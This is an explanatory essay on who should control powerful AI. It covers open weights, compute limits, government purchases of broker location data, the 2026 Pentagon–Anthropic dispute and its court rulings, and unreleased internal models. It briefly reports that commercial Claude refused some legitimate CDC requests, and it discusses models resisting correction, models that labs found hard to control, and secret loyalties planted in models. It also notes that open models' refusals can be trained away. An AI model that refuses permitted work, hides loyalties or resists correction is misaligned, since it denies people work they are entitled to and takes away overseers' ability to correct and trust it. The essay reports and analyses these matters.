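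The same fact is also an argument against publication, because the developer cannot take back a dangerous model either, and anyone with modest resources can train away its refusals. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. By summer, a criminal may therefore be able to use an open model to attack a hospital's computers as capably as the best closed models could this winter, without any company watching. The delay gives defenders some time to repair their systems, but it helps much less against threats that no repair can stop, such as a newly designed disease.

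Open weights also give people only limited protection from secret loyalties. Outsiders can test the weights freely, but developers rarely publish the training data, which was the most useful evidence in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. A developer could even spread a secret loyalty more widely through a popular free model than through a paid one.

Forethought's proposal to share capabilities with chosen institutions is a compromise. Courts, legislatures, competitors and independent laboratories would get the strongest models, and the public would get them later or with safeguards. This would prevent any one group from having exclusive access while keeping the most dangerous abilities away from most criminals. Somebody would still have to choose the institutions. A sensible rule might allow a model to be published unless tests show that it has seriously dangerous abilities, but a developer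 could then avoid the rule by testing badly.

### What a compute limit requires

Chips are easier to control than data because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and large clusters use enough electricity to be noticed. A copied database has none of these properties. A limit on compute could therefore constrain frontier developers more than privacy law has constrained data brokers.

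A cap on compute would also need a much stronger enforcer. Officials would have to know where the chips were, inspect private data centres and switch off machines whose owners refused to comply. They would need similar arrangements abroad, or the work would move there. If training costs kept falling, they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. An agency with these powers could also decide which companies got compute. Forethought's researchers therefore advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

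## Who should hold the power: companies, governments or the public

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Mass surveillance would draw on records that companies had collected from people's phones and apps, the practice Zuboff criticizes. Autonomous weapons are an early step towards the obedient army that worries Forethought. Whichever side won, a handful of people in a company or one government department would decide how the AI could be used.

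### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

A weather app needs a phone's location to show the local forecast. If the app's developer has agreed to include a data broker's code, the phone also sends its location to the broker, which can sell a record of where the phone has been. *Unopposed Motion* (2026), a court filing by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes how the broker X-Mode paid developers to include its code. Its sources included a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app, and its customers included the American military.

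The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records, but intelligence agencies interpret the ruling narrowly. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, thinks it does not cover data that anyone can buy, and lets its analysts search a database of phone locations in the United States with only internal approval. The main law on stored electronic records, passed in 1986, restricts what agencies can demand from communications companies but does not cover purchases from brokers.

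Data brokers collect enormous quantities of location data and sell it to the government at low prices. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that one broker that sells to the government was collecting more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid $420,000, or a few cents a phone at most, for data from tens of millions of phones, partly to see whether people were obeying curfews.

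In March 2026 the heads of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed that their agencies buy Americans' location data. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) cited this in a letter to Congress from the attorneys general of 17 states. The letter also describes a broker, owned by the major airlines, that let several agencies search five billion ticketing records by passenger. In 2022 an advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence conceded that the government could never have ordered billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had a similar effect.

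### What AI adds

These location records can help identify a phone's owner, even though, as some defenders of the purchases point out, they usually label the phone with a code and leave out the owner's name. A phone that spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at another probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second, and other records may show who that is. If an analyst needed an hour to identify each owner, 10 million phones would take about 5,500 analysts a year. AI could do the work without them and add each person's browsing records, social media posts and car journeys.

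Governments have only begun to use AI this way. The ACLU and CDT report that American border officials use software to flag drivers whose journeys look suspicious, and that the State Department uses AI to search online posts for "alleged terrorist sympathies". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a government could use AI to list everyone who disagrees with it on any number of issues.

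Such a system could also harm people by misjudging them. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them. An error rate of only 1 per cent across 10 million people would give officials a false picture of 100,000.

Zuboff has long warned that company and state surveillance may merge. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she argues that after the attacks of September 2001, US security agencies came to value companies that could collect data more freely than the government, and the government lost interest in new privacy laws. Government purchases from data brokers fit this account well. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Scott (2026) uses Zuboff's term to warn of powerful AI in a society of "mass datafication fueled by surveillance capitalism".

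"Fusion" still overstates what exists in the United States. The airlines' broker closed its programme after press reports and pressure from members of Congress, so the public can break some of these links. A company can also refuse to supply the software that analyses the data.

### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance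 of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Scott cites a New York Times report that the government wanted to analyse commercial data in bulk, including Americans' locations and web browsing.

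Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

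The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

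Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei the next morning about new contract language, saying, "I think we are very close here." By April the government was also discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had acted under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

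Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. By August, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a copy the military had installed, or see what the military asked it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI suppliers, but ruled that the wider punishment was illegal.

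The other case (No. 26-1049) went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

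The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in Lin's case is about an "adversary" who might sabotage or maliciously tamper with a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit, passed in 2018, also covers a risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, took "manipulate" to mean any skilful control, whatever the motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises this interpretation because it could turn an openly stated contract term into a security risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court.

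The majority also answered the point about installed copies. The military will want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges thought the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Control over training new versions is a real source of power, even for a developer that cannot change the copies it has already supplied.

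Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that officials were retaliating for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought they had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

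*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling leaves in place a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

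### The case for an elected government

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The 2023 pause letter used almost the same phrase about the same industry. The principle is sound because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

A private limit might also cause trouble during a military operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to it. Still, a commander could reasonably want to know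 before the fighting starts what a supplier will allow.

Restrictions can obstruct ordinary public work too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to use another supplier, but much weaker reasons to bar every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic or to make the company supply something it considers unsafe. Refusing to sell is usually a small power compared with commanding an army. It would become a large one if every capable developer refused the same thing, because the companies would then have made a rule for the whole government.

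Hegseth also treats the executive as the entire elected government. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the executive's own lawyers would often decide what was lawful. The ACLU and CDT cite a law that let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly decided that this included records of virtually every phone call in the United States, and the National Security Agency collected them for nearly a decade. Neither Congress nor the public had clearly agreed to that, and the people affected could hardly challenge a programme they did not know about.

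### Why the company's supporters wanted a law

Several groups that campaign for privacy and civil rights took Anthropic's side. *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Department of Defense's Power Grab*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, objects to a government forcing a company to abandon its own safeguards. The coalition of more than 240 organisations also had a practical reason to act early, warning that surveillance infrastructure is "near impossible to claw back" once it exists.

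The same groups asked Congress for legislation, because a contract protects the public poorly. It binds only those who sign it, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. A company can also change its terms. Anthropic's ban was also narrower than the words "mass surveillance" suggest. ACLU and CDT cite reports that the company did not object to Claude being used on data collected under foreign intelligence law, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

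A law could cover every agency and every supplier. Amodei also wants one, and in June 2026 he proposed that Congress close what campaigners call the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

In 2024 Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to certain foreign adversaries, but it left American agencies free to buy the same data. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to stop the purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The attorneys general list other bills that failed despite support from both parties. They are more hopeful about a new version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which EPIC has also endorsed.

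Reformers have tried to attach this change to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Existing approvals allow the collection to continue until about March 2027, which reduced the leverage reformers gained from the deadline. The lapse did not affect purchases from brokers.

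In November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were leading an effort to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that they and their allies hoped to use the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably want reforms. If they succeed, reformers will lose the bill they were counting on, and the purchases can continue.

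### Whom the ethics camp trusts

Critics in the ethics camp mostly look to legislatures, courts and organised members of the public, such as unions, civil rights groups and people who live near data centres. They distrust companies that present themselves as guardians. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that companies use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. They think that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that a careful developer would therefore build tools for defined tasks. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are also wary of talk about distant catastrophe because it can draw attention away from what companies do now.

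Some of the industry's history supports this charge. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that looks primitive today, because it feared misuse. When it released the full model nine months later, it had seen no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already published. The delay may have been sensible, but it also gave the public the impression that OpenAI had built something remarkable.

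The charge fits the Pentagon dispute less well. Anthropic's talk of safety led to a punishment that the company told the courts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Hegseth mocked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Many people in the safety camp also want to ban the product that these companies most hope to sell, which would work against the companies' interests.

The institutions that ethics critics prefer have a mixed record. Lin's ruling protected a company that had criticised the government, but the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in place. In Saline, the residents' representatives voted against a data centre but got it anyway. Congress has known about the purchases for years. A legislature has more right than a company to decide these questions, but that right does little good if the legislature doesn't use it.

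### The safety camp's guardians

People in the safety camp disagree about whom to trust. Some trust careful companies. Anthropic's founders reasoned that if powerful AI was coming anyway, developers who took the risks seriously should be among the leaders. Others want governments to license and audit developers.

A third group prefers an international body. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body could reassure rival countries that the others were not secretly racing ahead, but each country would have to let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive data centres.

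Others would not trust anyone to develop superhuman AI yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban would give the public a more direct say than a licensing agency would, although the statement did not specify how to measure public support.

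Rose Hadshar warns that efforts to control companies could help officials seize power, and the Pentagon dispute makes that warning more concrete. Congress passed the 2018 law to protect government systems, and an official used it against a company that refused to let him decide how its model would be used. A licensing law could give such an official more leverage. If Anthropic needed the president's approval to release each new version of Claude, the president could withhold it until Anthropic accepted an "any lawful use" clause, and might never have to give the real reason.

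Competition did not protect Anthropic either. Tom Davidson had warned that a government refused by one company could turn to another. The Pentagon did so, turning to OpenAI, though OpenAI said its agreement had safeguards.

This is a reason to write regulators' powers narrowly, not to leave companies alone. The law that applies only where an adversary is involved gave Lin a reason to stop Hegseth, while the broader law left him free to act. A licensing law could give decisions to an independent agency, require published reasons and forbid officials to bargain over unrelated contract terms. A president who ignored the courts could still evade these protections, but one who obeyed them would have much less room to coerce companies.

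### Models that stay inside the company

The companies may soon face a harder choice about access to their models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training them.

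If a company never releases a model, criminals cannot rent it, but the company then has exclusive access, which Forethought's researchers count among the conditions for a coup. At the rate METR measured for the doubling of task length, a company that kept its latest year of progress private would have a model able to handle tasks about ten times as long as its best public model could. Even a company with no plans for a coup might use the private model to design the next one, leaving the public further behind.

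Secrecy would also make outside testing harder. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is clearly true if the model can write the company's code or access its computers. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic has already tried something between secrecy and general release. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It also gave access to parts of the government. This resembles Forethought's proposal to share strong capabilities with several institutions, but Anthropic chose the institutions, and one that it left out, such as a hospital, had nobody to appeal to.

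The different guardians would handle an unreleased model in different ways.

| Who decides about the model | What this could prevent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company's executives | Criminals getting the model | Executives use it to extend their own power, and few outsiders know |
| A president or a single agency | A company acting alone | The president or agency gets exclusive access |
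| Several independent institutions, such as a court, a legislature and a rival developer | One group keeping the strongest tools to itself | More people are in a position to leak or misuse the model |
| A legislature that bans such models | Anyone in the country using one lawfully | A foreign developer builds one, or a company continues in secret |

Sharing a model among independent institutions is the best way to prevent one company from having exclusive access to it. It would also appeal to some ethics critics, because courts and legislatures would no longer have to rely on a company's account of its own product. But sharing works only if the institutions can keep the model secure. If the company itself cannot control the model, giving it to a legislature would mostly spread the danger, and the case for stopping development is much stronger.

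The choice also has to begin before the model exists, because by the time a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release, its executives already have exclusive access to it. Outsiders and the institutions that might share large internal models would therefore need to know about them while they are in training.

### Promises and conduct

Amodei has been unusually frank about his industry's power. Asked on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered that no one had. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies, after several kinds of government, among those that might abuse AI to gain power. He pointed out that they control data centres and models and have daily contact with huge numbers of people. His candour is useful, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a way to overrule him.

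Anthropic addresses a similar concern in the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The document describes how the model should behave, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Like Forethought's researchers, Anthropic reasons that software should be able to refuse an illegitimate order, as the people it replaces could.

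The constitution has two important limits. It covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. These exceptions could matter most where a coup would need help. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, which in practice means accepting correction and retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since if models could resist correction, one with bad values might do so too. But executives who wanted a more obedient model could train one. The constitution therefore protects better against a customer or one dishonest employee than against a determined leadership.

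Other companies have abandoned promises when circumstances changed. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but the company removed that commitment in February 2025. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. Such changes can be reasonable, but nobody outside these companies could vote on or appeal against them.

Anthropic's refusal in February is better evidence of sincerity than any document, because the company accepted a serious risk to keep its word. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of what the company was earning by August, but the wider ban on contractors threatened much more, and Hegseth had threatened it in person before Anthropic refused. The refusal shows what Anthropic does under government pressure, but nobody yet knows how it would handle the temptation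 of having the strongest model to itself. Its cuts to METR's report show that commercial interests already limit what outsiders learn.

Employees are one of the few checks on a company's leaders, but a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can act. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

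OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It may have had good grounds, because a developer has to protect its models and research from theft, and even a well-meaning employee can be careless. Outsiders cannot judge, since OpenAI controls most of the evidence. The three wrote that the dismissals might already have discouraged their colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the dismissals weakened an important check, even if OpenAI was right about the rules. No company can credibly judge its own dismissals, but an independent body could examine the evidence in confidence and protect employees who had acted properly.
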